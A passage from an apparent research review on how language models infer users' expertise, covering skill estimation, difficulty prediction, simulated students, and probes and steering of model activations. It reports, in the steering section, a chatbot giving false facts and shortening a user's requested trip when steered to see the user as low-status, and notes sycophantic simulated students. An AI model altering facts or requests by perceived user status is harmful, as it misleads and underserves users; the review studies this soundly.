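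Participants rated only skills that the models had listed, so if someone knew accounting well but never mentioned it on Slack, the omission didn't count as an error. The 21 points therefore describe only how accurately the best model rated the listed skills. The skills it missed could matter more to a company that wants to find its experts.

More messages didn't reliably reduce errors. Errors were fairly large for people who had written very little, but varied about as much for people with thousands of messages as for people with a few hundred. Watanabe and Ishimaru suggest that many messages were acknowledgements, small talk or scheduling, and that people did much of their work outside Slack. This resembles the problem with passive answer records, where more evidence of the same kind doesn't supply what's missing.

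### Shoppers and a knowledge test

In *RecQuest*, Kostric, Gadiraju and Balog (2026) compared models' estimates of people's knowledge with test results rather than self-ratings. They recruited 515 people online and assigned each person one product type from bicycles, laptops, digital cameras, running shoes and smartwatches. Participants first judged 30 factual statements about that type of product. They then read a short story about a need, such as photographing distant birds, and had up to fifteen minutes to find the matching product by talking to a shopping assistant.

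The researchers labelled people in the bottom fifth of test scores "novice", those in the top fifth "expert" and everyone in between "intermediate". They had also asked people to rate their own expertise, but those ratings were only weakly related to the test scores.

Experts and novices wrote slightly differently. Experts averaged 17.3 words per message and novices 14.0. Experts mentioned 9.0 technical features per conversation and novices 6.8. Camera experts more often used words such as "autofocus", while novices wrote about "birds" and "zoom".

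Two language models, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.3 70B, estimated each person's level from the conversation, with several kinds of prompt. The researchers also trained two smaller models on 310 labelled conversations and tested them on the other 205. The table shows some of the results, followed by two baselines calculated from the 20–60–20 split of labels. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three levels.

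| Method | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, trained on the task | 0.524 | 0.353 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on the task | 0.519 | 0.286 |
| Llama 3.3, whole conversation, with examples | 0.490 | 0.357 |
| Llama 3.3, key phrases first, no examples | 0.417 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, key phrases first, with examples | 0.417 | 0.379 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, whole conversation, no examples | 0.305 | 0.296 |
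| Always "intermediate" | about 0.60 | about 0.25 |
| Random choice of level | about 0.33 | about 0.31 |

If the test conversations had the same mix of levels, always answering "intermediate" would have been more accurate than every model. ModernBERT came closest to that accuracy because it usually answered "intermediate", so it missed most novices and experts, the people who would most need an assistant to change its explanations. Llama 3.3 did best on macro-F1 when it first listed the technical phrases the user had introduced, but even then it scored only modestly better than random guessing.

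The phrase-listing prompt addresses the possibility that users copy technical terms from the shopping assistant. The assistant used terms such as "16x optical zoom" in its recommendations, so a novice could learn them and repeat them a minute later. An estimate based on the whole transcript could wrongly count the assistant's vocabulary as evidence of the user's knowledge.

The design may also have hidden some expertise. When someone listed several requirements at once, the assistant asked which mattered most before continuing, which kept the conversation going but interrupted anyone who knew exactly what they wanted. Kostric and colleagues acknowledge that talkativeness, command of English and personality also affect how people write. The study tested only small and medium-sized models, so its results don't show that larger or newer ones would fail. Still, the test scores make it a harder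 and more informative check than the Slack study.

### Typing rhythm and a person's own history

The most accurate estimates of self-rated expertise come from *ExPerT*, a system that also records how people type. Its developers recruited 40 students in chemistry, computing and business, and gave each a 25-minute research task in all three subjects. Before sending each question to a chatbot, the students rated their expertise on its topic from 1 (novice) to 5 (expert). This produced 1,270 rated questions, 651 from self-rated novices and only 45 from self-rated experts.

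For each word of a question, the system recorded how long the student held each key, the time between keystrokes, the typing speed and the number of deletions. GPT-4.1 received the question, the typing data and ten other rated questions from the same student. The table gives the average error, measured in levels. The "always novice" row is calculated from the number of questions at each level.

| Method | Average error |
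|---|---|
| In-Dialogue Learning, the best earlier method tested | 1.162 |
| Always "novice" | 0.95 |
| Typing only, with ten rated examples | 0.790 |
| Text only, with ten rated examples | 0.488 |
| Text and typing, with ten rated examples | 0.398 |

The paper's headline result is a 65.7 percent reduction in error, from 1.162 to 0.398, but the earlier method was less accurate than always answering "novice". GPT-4.1 achieved most of the improvement from text alone when given the ten rated examples. It was prompted to work out the student's usual level from those examples first, and normally to move no more than one level from it. A program that ignored the new question and repeated the student's usual rating for that subject might therefore do quite well. The study doesn't report that comparison, which would show how much the new question contributed to GPT-4.1's accuracy.

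Typing data reduced the error from 0.488 to 0.398, apparently because students who rated themselves higher typed technical terms faster and more evenly. One novice's question contained accounting phrases such as "Elimination of investments in subsidiaries against equity", which closely matches the task instructions. The novice pressed backspace 39 times while typing "accounting", and the system cited such corrections when it classified the student as a novice.

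Combining the text with the typing data could also correct errors made from either alone. One expert student asked the chatbot to "tell me everything that you know" about two ways of scheduling computer processes. GPT-4.1 classified the student as a novice from the text alone, but gave the right level when it also had the typing data. A self-rated beginner typed fluently and seemed proficient from the typing data alone, but including the wording of the question corrected the estimate.

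This advantage depends on people typing their own questions, because a pasted or dictated question would leave no typing pattern to analyze. The experiment disabled copying and pasting, so students had to type any jargon themselves. Typing also varies with tiredness, the keyboard and physical disability. The system did worse when its examples came from other students.

The self-ratings in this study seem to have been somewhat related to knowledge. In a nine-question quiz after the tasks, students who called themselves novices averaged 5.1 to 5.8 right answers, depending on the subject, while those who called themselves proficient or expert averaged more than 7. The shoppers' ratings were much less informative. One likely reason is that the students were rating their knowledge of academic subjects, one of which was usually close to their own degree, whereas few shoppers have ever been tested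 on running shoes.

### Asking a diagnostic question

An assistant can also ask. Cao and Huang call their method for doing this PASSING. It uses five levels of skill: novice, advanced beginner, competent, proficient and expert. When someone asks a question, the method works as follows:

1. A language model drafts an answer and maps the concepts a person would need in order to understand it.
2. It opens a form with five headings, which cover what the person knows, what kind of information they rely on, how they pick out what matters, how they decide, and how involved they feel.
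3. It chooses what to ask from 13 strategies. One is to ask how a concept differs from a similar one, and another is to ask for a case in which a rule breaks down.
4. It chooses how to ask from 8 more strategies, such as starting with one simplified part of a difficult idea or asking for an example from the person's experience.
5. It reads the reply and fills in whatever headings it can. It repeats the process until the form is complete or it reaches a limit on the number of questions.
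6. It estimates the person's level from the form and the conversation, then writes an answer to suit.

Cao and Huang's system developed its strategies by practising on simulated users, played by GPT-4o mini, whose levels were known. After each round, a language model analysed which questions had helped and why, and turned the results into general advice for the next round.

In one example, a user asks why telescopes with large apertures can see fainter objects. The system asks whether the user knows what light-gathering power is and how it differs from magnification. The user replies that a bigger aperture shows more, but this seemed mainly about zooming in. The system then asks how to collect more rainwater and how that might relate to a telescope. The user guesses that a wider opening catches more rain, so perhaps a bigger telescope catches more light. The system classifies the user as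 an advanced beginner and explains that doubling the aperture roughly quadruples the light.

The first question is a good diagnostic because it separates two ideas that a person could easily confuse while using all the right words, much as one addition problem would have exposed Benny's rule for decimals. The second question is closer to teaching, because the comparison with rain nearly gives away the answer. A good reply to it usefully shows that the user can follow a hint, but not that they already knew the answer.

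The form is less convincing. From those two replies, the system recorded that the user felt "detached" and made "intuitive" decisions. In Cao and Huang's scheme, intuitive decisions indicate an expert, yet the system classified this user as an advanced beginner. The estimate may well be right, but the form's entries don't explain it.

### How much the questions helped

Cao and Huang ran two kinds of test. The first, mentioned in the first section, measured agreement between runs rather than accuracy. Its questions came from two collections of exam questions, MMLU-Pro and ARC-MCAS, and not from real users, so there was no true level to find and "unknown" was arguably the best answer. When asked directly, GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.41 on MMLU-Pro. Taking a majority vote over several answers raised this to 0.85.

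The second test measured accuracy. Language models played users at assigned levels, and ten graduate students did the same in separate conversations. PASSING asked an average of 1.2 questions. The table shows the percentage of users whose level each approach identified correctly.

| Model and questions | Question alone, simulated users | PASSING, simulated users | PASSING, students playing a role |
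|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | 16.0% | 77.1% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4o, ARC-MCAS | 20.0% | 87.4% | 76.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MMLU-Pro | 20.0% | 77.1% | 67.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ARC-MCAS | 22.0% | 78.9% | 56.0% |

On average, PASSING identified the level of 80 percent of the simulated users and 67 percent of the role-players. Accuracy from the question alone was about what chance would give. The test's design guarantees this, because the wording of an exam question is unrelated to the level a researcher later assigns to the person supposedly asking it. With five equally common levels, any method that reads only the question would be right 20 percent of the time on average. Real people's questions contain at least some information about them, so the gain from asking would probably be smaller in practice.

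The assigned levels also make PASSING's task easier than it would be with real users, whose knowledge may be patchy and fit no level well. The simulated users and the students followed the same written profiles of each level, and the students also had sample replies and a list of concepts they were supposed to know. The system judged them with a form based on the same theory of skill as the profiles. Even so, accuracy was lower with students than with simulated users in every case.

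Even so, about 97 percent of the estimates for simulated users were within one level of the assigned one. The exceptions were mostly experts. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o recognised all 14 novices but only one of 14 experts, and it placed six of the other experts two or more levels too low. One or two questions may be enough to find out that someone lacks a basic idea, but not to find the limits of what an expert knows.

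It is also unclear whether the MMLU-Pro test was independent. The paper assigns 70 questions to developing the strategies and 50 to the evaluation, but its detailed results for PASSING cover 70 cases. If the system was tested on the questions used to develop its strategies, those scores would be somewhat too high.

Simulated users had produced an even faster improvement in David and colleagues' work on computer support. They gave 63 people a questionnaire about their technical skills, grouped the results into three typical profiles, and had language models play hundreds of users based on them. Their program updates its estimate of a user's skill after each message:

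new estimate = α × score of the latest message + (1 − α) × old estimate

The weight α shrinks as messages accumulate, so early messages count most. The first message cut the average error by 55 to 65 percent. With Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, the error fell from 1.14 to 0.51 on the five-point scale. It rose to 0.74 after the second message and stayed above 0.51 through the fifth, the last reported.

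The quick success may come largely from stereotypes. The instructions for low-skill users suggested characters such as traditional craftspeople who work entirely by hand. Another language model scored how well each conversation matched the user's profile and how natural it sounded, and the researchers discarded the low-scoring conversations. This would remove experts who wrote casually and novices who had copied a technical term, who are the hardest people to judge.

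AI assistants ask students what they already know less often than human tutors do. *TeachLM* (2025) compared the two on student projects that required programming. Human tutors almost always checked whether the student could already program, while most models did so in 50 to 80 percent of cases. GPT-5 was among the best models. Most models scored between 40 and 45 percent on a broader measure of how much they found out about a student's skills, goals and needs.

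### Following a learner through a conversation

A tutor has to keep revising its estimate of what a student knows during a lesson. In *Conversational Learning Diagnosis via Reasoning Multi-Turn Interactive Learning* (2026), a system built on GPT-4.1 inferred a student's state from a tutoring conversation and used it to predict the final outcome. It was more accurate than knowledge tracing models, including DKT, on two sets of conversations. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding that the text of a conversation contains useful information missing from a list of marks.

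Longer lessons seem to be harder for language models. Tio and colleagues tested tutoring sessions of up to 100 turns, in which the tutor had to choose topics in a sensible order, ask questions and work out from the replies what the student had learned. General-purpose models did worse on their own than when a small separate program chose the topics based on a language model's yes-or-no verdict on each reply. They conclude that larger models alone won't solve the problem.

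But a tutor that chooses topics badly could fail this test even if it judged every reply correctly, so the result doesn't measure knowledge inference alone. The students were also simulated. The small program trained on artificial students who could never answer well until they had mastered every earlier topic, whereas Benny often answered well without that mastery.

### False beliefs and missing knowledge

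A scale from novice to expert doesn't capture false beliefs. The telescope user thought that a large aperture worked mainly by zooming in. PASSING's question revealed this, but the user then read in the final answer that they were on the right track, and not that magnification was something different. Someone with a false belief needs to learn that it is wrong, in addition to getting the explanation they would need if they had no idea why large telescopes show fainter objects.

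Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, tested whether recent models can make this kind of distinction. They used transcripts of online mathematics tutoring and selected 100 moments at which a pupil had gone wrong. Two researchers sorted them independently into six categories:

- the pupil was uncertain or had a technical problem
- the pupil used numbers or context from a different problem
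- the pupil chose the wrong operation, such as multiplying instead of dividing
- the pupil had a mistaken mathematical idea, such as believing that 0 × n = n
- the pupil had the right method but made a slip
- the transcript didn't contain enough information to tell.

The two researchers disagreed about 29 of the 100 cases, which gave a kappa of 0.588. They settled these by discussion, without seeing the models' answers. GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 then sorted the same cases, using the full instructions and 17 worked examples.

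The models' agreement with the final human labels ranged from 0.524 for GPT-5.6 Terra to 0.597 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Their agreement with each other was much higher, between 0.755 and 0.781. They tended to make the same mistakes, especially diagnosing a mistaken idea when the researchers had chosen a different label. They also offered a diagnosis when the researchers thought the transcript didn't support one. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a newer model running with maximum reasoning, did no better, at 0.594.

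Asking a second model may not reveal errors in the first model's estimate of what a person knows. Three models that all tend to find misconceptions too readily will agree on wrong diagnoses, just as repeated runs of one model can agree without being right. A tutor that acted on such a diagnosis would reteach an idea to a pupil who had only miscalculated.

The models agreed with the final labels about as much as the two researchers had agreed with each other before discussing the cases, so the results don't show that the models were worse than people. The comparison is not quite fair to either side, because the models were judged against labels the researchers had already debated. Cohn and colleagues also deliberately chose more cases that are hard to tell apart, so agreement on ordinary mistakes might be higher. With only 100 cases, the differences between the models are too small to rank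 them.

The researchers may have disagreed more because of limited evidence than because of limited skill. The transcripts often contained only a few lines around the wrong answer, and a pupil who says "12" instead of "15" may have slipped or misunderstood. The tutor could have found out by asking how the pupil got 12, but anyone reading the transcript later has to guess.

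## Whether language models can tell what people find hard

When a person has written only a few lines in a conversation, an estimate of what they know must depend largely on what people like them usually know. Suppose a user mentions compound interest in a way that is twice as likely from someone who understands it as from someone who doesn't. If 30 percent of users understand it, the probability that this user does is 0.46. An assistant that assumed 80 percent of users understand it would estimate 0.89, and might skip an explanation the user needs.

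Exams offer a way to check such assumptions, because many people have answered the same questions. A model with a good sense of what people know should be able to rank the questions roughly in order of difficulty. The test is indirect, since exam candidates aren't the general public, but it compares the model's ranking with real people's answers.

### Twenty-one models and four exams

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, tested 21 models on 4,183 questions. The questions came from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), Cambridge English reading tests, and the two halves of the SAT, an American college admission test. More than 300 medical students had tried each USMLE question. The SAT questions were labelled only easy, medium or hard.

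In one part of the study, each model saw a question with its correct answer and predicted how hard people would find the question. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and real difficulty.

| Exam | Average of 21 models | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | GPT-5, average of four prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USMLE | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Cambridge reading | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
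| SAT Reading and Writing | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| SAT Math | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| All four | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.47 |

Some small, old models pull down the overall average, which would be about 0.34 without the five weakest. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.1 at answering the questions but worse at predicting their difficulty. This wasn't true of every exam. On the medical questions, GPT-5 predicted difficulty most accurately of all 21 models. The models' predictions bunched at the easy end of the scale, especially those of the more advanced models.

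In the other part of the study, the models took the exams themselves. Li and colleagues treated them as a class of 21 students and used the Rasch model to estimate how hard each question was for them. The rank correlation between these estimates and human difficulty was 0.13 on the medical exam and 0.39 on SAT Math. Li and colleagues conclude that the models' own results are a worse guide to human difficulty than their ratings. This is true of the best judges' ratings, but the average judge's ratings were about as poor a guide as the exam results.

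The main reason is that the models got too few questions wrong. If every model gets two questions right, their answers can't show which one is harder. Of the third of medical questions that people found hardest, about 70 percent were solved by at least nine in ten models. The figure was 32 percent on SAT Math and about a quarter on the two reading exams.

The models' ratings agreed more with one another than with people's results. Because the models shared many errors, averaging their ratings helped only a little. On SAT Math, averaging the best models raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.66. On the medical exam, adding weaker models to the best one immediately lowered the correlation.

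### What the averaged prompts add

Li and colleagues also told each model to rate the questions as a weak, average or strong student would. A single role could make a model's ratings better or worse, but averaging the ratings from all three roles and the plain prompt raised the overall correlation from 0.28 to 0.35. GPT-5's correlation rose from 0.34 to 0.47 and GPT-4.1's from 0.44 to 0.51, so a single rating from the plain prompt understates what these models can do.

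Li and colleagues attribute the gain to random errors cancelling out, not to successful imitation of students, but that may be only part of the explanation. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed results for what appear to be the same 1,338 SAT reading and writing questions. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 called most of the questions easy and correctly identified none of the hard ones. When told to respond as a weak student, it identified some of them, and its rank correlation rose from 0.38 to 0.50 without any averaging. The role apparently led GPT-5 to distinguish between questions it had previously rated the same.

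### Newer models and other exams

Wang and colleagues also tested newer models on 217 questions from the same kind of test. GPT-5.4 labelled only 3 of the 65 hard questions as hard and 37 of them as easy. It labelled 37.3 percent of all the questions correctly, compared with the 35.5 percent it would have got by labelling every question easy. GPT-4.1 got 61.8 percent right with random variation in its output turned off. GPT-5 got 49.8 percent right with minimal reasoning but only 39.2 percent with the default, longer reasoning.

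Most of GPT-5.4's error was in the level of difficulty rather than the order. Its rank correlation was 0.40, compared with 0.50 for GPT-4.1 at default settings. A test designer with some real results can correct ratings that are consistently too low, but an assistant usually has no such results for its users.

Ten models made a similar error on Brazil's national school-leaving exam, generally rating questions as easier than they were. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (Brant, Kühn and Pang, 2026) had them rate the difficulty of 1,031 questions from 1 to 10. The best rank correlation between ratings and actual difficulty was 0.37, from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Always guessing the average difficulty gave a typical error of 1.19 points, smaller than the best model's 1.40. The test may understate the models' ability because they worked from English translations and, for 38 percent of the questions,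 from written descriptions of pictures.

Brant and colleagues also told four of the models which country a student was from, to see whether they would adjust their ratings for different populations. The ratings changed only slightly, and in different directions for different models and subjects. This matters for an assistant with users around the world, because a topic that most pupils in one country have studied may be new to pupils in another.

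*LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) tested a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on medical exams. Its difficulty predictions reached a rank correlation of 0.443 on 201 USMLE questions, compared with 0.25 for the best entry in a 2024 competition on the same questions. It reached 0.488 on 158 questions from the licensing exam for American physician assistants. Opus 5 may not be better than GPT-5, whose 0.36 came from a larger set of USMLE questions, because with only 201 questions chance could easily shift a correlation by 0.1. Still, these results don't suggest that stronger models must be worse judges of difficulty.

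How researchers ask for a judgement also matters. Xiong and colleagues had six open-weight models pick the harder question in each pair. They used the Bradley–Terry model to turn these choices into a score for each question, where the difference between two questions' scores determines the chance that one is judged harder than the other. This worked better than asking the models to rate each question separately. Combined with other information about the questions, the comparisons matched Opus 5, with correlations of 0.447 and 0.494.

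Experts' ratings of difficulty also agree only moderately with measured difficulty, as Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*. A correlation of 0.45 therefore doesn't show that a model is worse than an experienced teacher.

### Simulated examinees

To estimate how hard a question is, researchers can have a model play many different students and count their wrong answers, rather than ask it directly. This is difficult because the model usually knows the answer. In Li and colleagues' study, telling a model to be a weak student typically changed its exam score by less than one percentage point. GPT-4.1's score on the medical exam rose from 89.5 to 90.6 percent. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) introduces the term "competence leakage" for knowledge that a simulated learner shows but isn't supposed to have.

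Even so, simulated classes can be useful. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 631 mathematics questions from a national assessment of American pupils. When they asked models directly what percentage of pupils would answer correctly, the predictions barely correlated with the real percentages. They also simulated classes of 300 pupils, using official descriptions of four levels of achievement. Averaged across ten models, the simulated success rates correlated with the real ones at 0.72 to 0.74, depending on the grade. The three best models together reached 0.75 to 0.82, but the researchers chose them because they did best on these same questions.

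Acquaye and colleagues report that models that were worse at mathematics were better at simulating pupils. Gemma-2-9B, which answered 72 percent of the questions correctly itself, had correlations of 0.61 to 0.74, compared with 0.51 to 0.62 for Qwen2.5-32B, which answered 93 percent correctly. But Llama-3-8B, which answered 81 percent correctly, simulated pupils less well than either, so the type of model seems to matter at least as much as its mathematical ability.

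The simulated pupils also often made different mistakes from real pupils. Their most common wrong answer matched real pupils' on only 31 to 47 percent of questions. Choosing at random among three wrong options would produce a match a third of the time. Acquaye and colleagues put chance lower, at 20 to 25 percent, but that counts the correct answer as one of the options. Many pupils in a simulated class might therefore get .3 + .4 wrong without any of them giving Benny's answer of .07.

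More detailed instructions can make the simulations more realistic. Zhou and colleagues used a test of 15 fraction subtractions that 536 real pupils had taken. They identified five skills involved, such as borrowing from a whole number, and told the model which ones each simulated pupil had. Without these profiles, Gemini 3.0 Flash produced only three different patterns of right and wrong answers for 536 simulated pupils, while the real pupils had produced 267. The rank correlation between how hard the questions were for simulated pupils and for real ones was 0.24. Giving each simulated pupil a random set of skills raised the correlation to 0.86, and matching the mix of skills to that of the real pupils raised it to 0.90.

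That is a large gain, but from a very small test. The questions have been public for decades and may have been in the models' training data. The estimate of the class's skills also came from the same pupils whose results the model had to reproduce. Profiles made the rankings worse for one of the eight models, Qwen 3.5 27B. The result mainly shows that a strong model can work out which questions someone will get wrong when given a list of what they can't do, which an assistant talking to a stranger doesn't have.

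Other fixes restrict what a model can use. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* describes a simulated reader that first takes a limited number of statements from a text, then answers questions using only those. This brought several models' scores closer to those of real pupils. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) outlines a method where a second model estimates the probability that a person of a given background knows a fact, and the simulation uses the fact with that probability. But this requires a good estimate of what such people know, which the simulation was supposed to provide.

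A more direct approach is to train a model on real results. In *Multimodal Item Parameter Estimation using Simulated Response Probabilities* (2026), a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained for the task reached a correlation of 0.85 with measured difficulty, compared with 0.68 and 0.75 for two older methods. This approach suits an exam board with thousands of past results, but it is less practical for an assistant, which people can ask about any subject.

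### Simulated students in conversation

Developers also use simulated students to train and test AI tutors, so the simulated students must respond to teaching as well as answer questions. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) used conversations between human tutors and pupils on Eedi to test how realistic simulated students are. They gave a model the conversation up to a pupil's turn, had it write the pupil's next message, and compared the result with the real one.

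The seven measures included the wording of the message, how it changed an estimate of the pupil's knowledge, and how well it fitted the tutor's real reply. The table shows the three easiest to interpret. The last column covers only cases where the real pupil made an error.

| Method | Same type of message | Both right or both wrong | Same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, simple instructions | 50% | 59% | 2% |
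| GPT-5 mini, with reasoning | 58% | 59% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on real conversations | 67% | 57% | 7% |
| GPT-4.1, given a summary of the pupil's behaviour in the whole conversation | 51% | 68% | 19% |

The prompted models did slightly better than the trained one at matching whether pupils answered correctly, but mainly because both the models and the pupils usually did. None of the methods reproduced errors well. Even with a summary that revealed the pupil's mistakes in advance, GPT-4.1 made the same error less than a fifth of the time. The simulated pupils also wrote differently from the real ones, whose messages averaged about four words, compared with eleven for one of the prompted methods.

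Some of the mismatches may come from a lack of information about each pupil. In *Who Am I?*, Duan, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore added pupils' earlier answers and conversations. With this history, GPT-5.4 matched whether a reply was right or wrong 47 percent of the time. A much smaller model they trained to summarise and use the history reached 52 percent, compared with 47 percent when trained without it, so the extra information helped only modestly.

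An AI tutor trained on unrealistic simulated students could learn to teach badly. In reinforcement learning, the tutor tries different replies, and training strengthens those that lead the student to a correct answer. Suppose that explaining a misconception leads 60 percent of real students to the right answer, while "check your work" leads only 20 percent to it. If the model playing the student can already solve the problem and answers correctly 95 percent of the time after either reply, training won't favor the explanation. Scarlatos and colleagues warn of this risk, but they didn't train a tutor to measure it.

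Realistic simulated students also have to revise their answers for the right reasons. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) proposes testing whether their revisions match what their assigned misconception would predict. A simulated Benny should go on adding .3 and .4 to get .07 until someone challenges his rule about decimal places. If he switched to .7 as soon as a tutor sounded doubtful, the tutor would appear to have corrected a misconception without finding out what it was. Methods for judging people's expertise, such as PASSING, carry a similar risk when researchers develop them on simulated users.

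### The curse of knowledge

People also find it hard to imagine not knowing something they know. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989) gave one group information about companies and asked them to forecast the companies' earnings. A second group knew the actual earnings and had to predict the first group's forecasts. Their predictions leaned towards the actual earnings, even though people in the second group had a financial incentive to ignore those figures. When people traded on their predictions in an experimental market, the bias fell by about half.

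In a better-known experiment from 1990, the psychologist Elizabeth Newton had people tap out the rhythms of familiar songs for listeners to identify. The tappers expected listeners to recognise about half of the songs, but the listeners recognised 3 out of 120. The tappers heard the tune in their heads as they tapped, and apparently couldn't set it aside when guessing what listeners would recognise.

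Hinds (1999), in *The Curse of Expertise*, similarly found that experts in practical skills were worse than people with moderate experience at predicting how long beginners would take to do a task. Techniques meant to correct the experts' underestimates didn't help. This resembles the findings that GPT-4.1 judged difficulty better than GPT-5 and that telling models to act like weak students hardly lowered their exam scores. People and many of the models usually err by expecting too much of those who know less.

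The comparison does less to explain why models make that error. The tappers seem to have projected their own experience onto the listeners. If models did the same, they should rate questions as harder when they get them wrong themselves. In Li and colleagues' study, a model's difficulty ratings predicted which questions it got wrong with an average AUC of only 0.56, barely better than chance. GPT-5 reached 0.67, so stronger models may project to some extent.

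The human experiments also varied what people knew while keeping other things roughly equal, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 differ in far more than knowledge. A closer equivalent would have one model rate the same questions with and without the answers. Li and colleagues always gave the judging models the correct answer, which may have made the questions look easier.

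## How assistants treat users they take to be novices or experts

An assistant's estimate of what a user knows affects the user only if it changes the reply. A simpler explanation may help a novice, but no user benefits from a less accurate answer. Researchers have looked for such changes by examining the models' internals, running experiments where different users ask the same question, and studying records of real conversations.

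### Reading a trait from a model's activations

As a language model reads a text, it converts each piece into a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list at every layer. A linear probe is a separate, very simple classifier that researchers train on those numbers. It multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and uses a logistic curve to turn the total into a probability:

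p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ))

Here the x's are activations and the w's are weights. With only two activations, 2 and −1, and weights of 0.8 and 0.3, the total would be 1.3 and the probability 0.79. Training adjusts the weights until the probability is high for conversations with people who have a trait and low for the rest. If such a simple calculation works, the activations must contain information correlated with the trait. The model may still not use that information when it replies.

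Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes to predict a user's age, gender, socioeconomic status and education from the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model. No suitable collection of real chats recorded these traits, so the researchers had language models write conversations for users with assigned traits, including 4,500 for education. On conversations kept out of training, the probes identified which of three education levels the user had been assigned with 96 percent accuracy. Asking the model directly gave the right level at most 60 percent of the time.

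Those conversations were probably easier to classify than real ones. The instructions required each conversation to reflect the user's education, and some instructions suggested that the user mention a diploma. When the researchers had GPT-4 check the conversations, it couldn't determine a user's education unless the text stated it. The probes may have learned how language models write when told to sound educated or uneducated.

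### A dashboard for the user

Chen and colleagues then built a chat window with a panel that showed the probes' estimates of the four traits, each with a confidence percentage. Users could correct a trait and have the chatbot answer again. Nineteen people tried it while asking for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the panel was right about age, gender and education 78 percent of the time on average.

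That is less impressive than it sounds, because a panel that always displayed "adult", "female" and "college" would have been right for at least 82 percent of the group's traits. All 19 participants had a college degree, 11 were women and nearly all were young adults. Averaged over all turns, accuracy was 70.4 percent for men and 58.6 percent for women, though with so few people the gap could be chance. The panel classified two women as men with only "some schooling", one when she asked for camping ideas and the other when she wrote that she owned no dresses, although neither remark indicates a person's level of schooling.

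To find out whether the model used these traits, Chen and colleagues trained a second set of probes and added a multiple of a probe's weights to the model's activations while it was writing. This method, called steering, pushes the model towards treating the user as, say, highly educated. For each trait, they steered the model in opposite directions on 30 questions. GPT-4 then judged which answer in each pair suited which kind of user, and for education it was right on all 30 pairs.

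Some of the changes were reasonable simplifications. When steered towards a user with little education, the chatbot described DNA as a special book of instructions for making a living thing. Other changes altered the facts. The chatbot first offered a user in Los Angeles both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after it was steered towards low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights. When another participant set his status to "low", the chatbot shortened the ten-day trip he had requested to eight days.

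### Words, users and expertise

In a talk about the dashboard, Viegas (2024), one of its designers, asked whether such a probe captures attributes of users or only of their words. The socioeconomic probe predicted a wealthy user from the message "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", but a novelist could type the same sentence while checking a line of dialogue. An education probe may similarly respond to long words rather than to the user's education.

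Probes trained on artificial cues can also fail in ordinary conversation. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, added statements or stereotyped hints about a user before 100 ordinary requests and trained probes on three open models. The probes' average F1 was 0.98 to 0.99 on new examples of the same kind, but 0.39 to 0.43 on natural chats. Probes trained on natural chats reached about 0.7 on such chats. However, the "correct" labels for the natural chats were the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, so even a perfect score would show only that a probe matched those answers, whose accuracy was unknown.

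*Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, a small study of Llama-3.2-3B, measured how quickly a probe's reading of the user's age changed when a new user took over the conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 48 conversations in which the new user announced the change after two messages, and 48 in which the change was unannounced. In one, a child talking about a teddy bear was replaced by an adult drafting a memo about project deadlines. The probe's reading changed almost at once after an announcement, and within about two turns on average without one.

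The study counted the first turn on which the probe gave the right new age, so it would have recorded an update even if the reading soon changed back. The switches were also far more obvious than most changes in knowledge, since a person who comes to understand compound interest still writes like the same person. When the researcher asked the model which age group the user belonged to, it mostly answered "child" whatever the conversation, although the probes could distinguish the groups. A model's stated estimate of its user can therefore differ from the information in its activations.

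Education is also a poor stand-in for knowledge of a particular subject. An electrician who left school at sixteen may know far more about wiring than a law professor. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for expertise more directly. They recorded a model's activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". They subtracted the average activations for the second group from the average for the first to get a direction, and scored a user's expertise by how far the model's activations lie along it.

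One study tested three open models from the Gemma-2 and Llama-3 families on 2,000 questions about 20 occupations, scoring each prompt along a direction in the model's internal activations. The score was nearly always higher when the prompt said the user worked in the relevant occupation than when it named an unrelated one. Steering the models along this direction made their answers harder to read, as measured by sentence length and vocabulary. Both results indicate that the direction is related to expertise.

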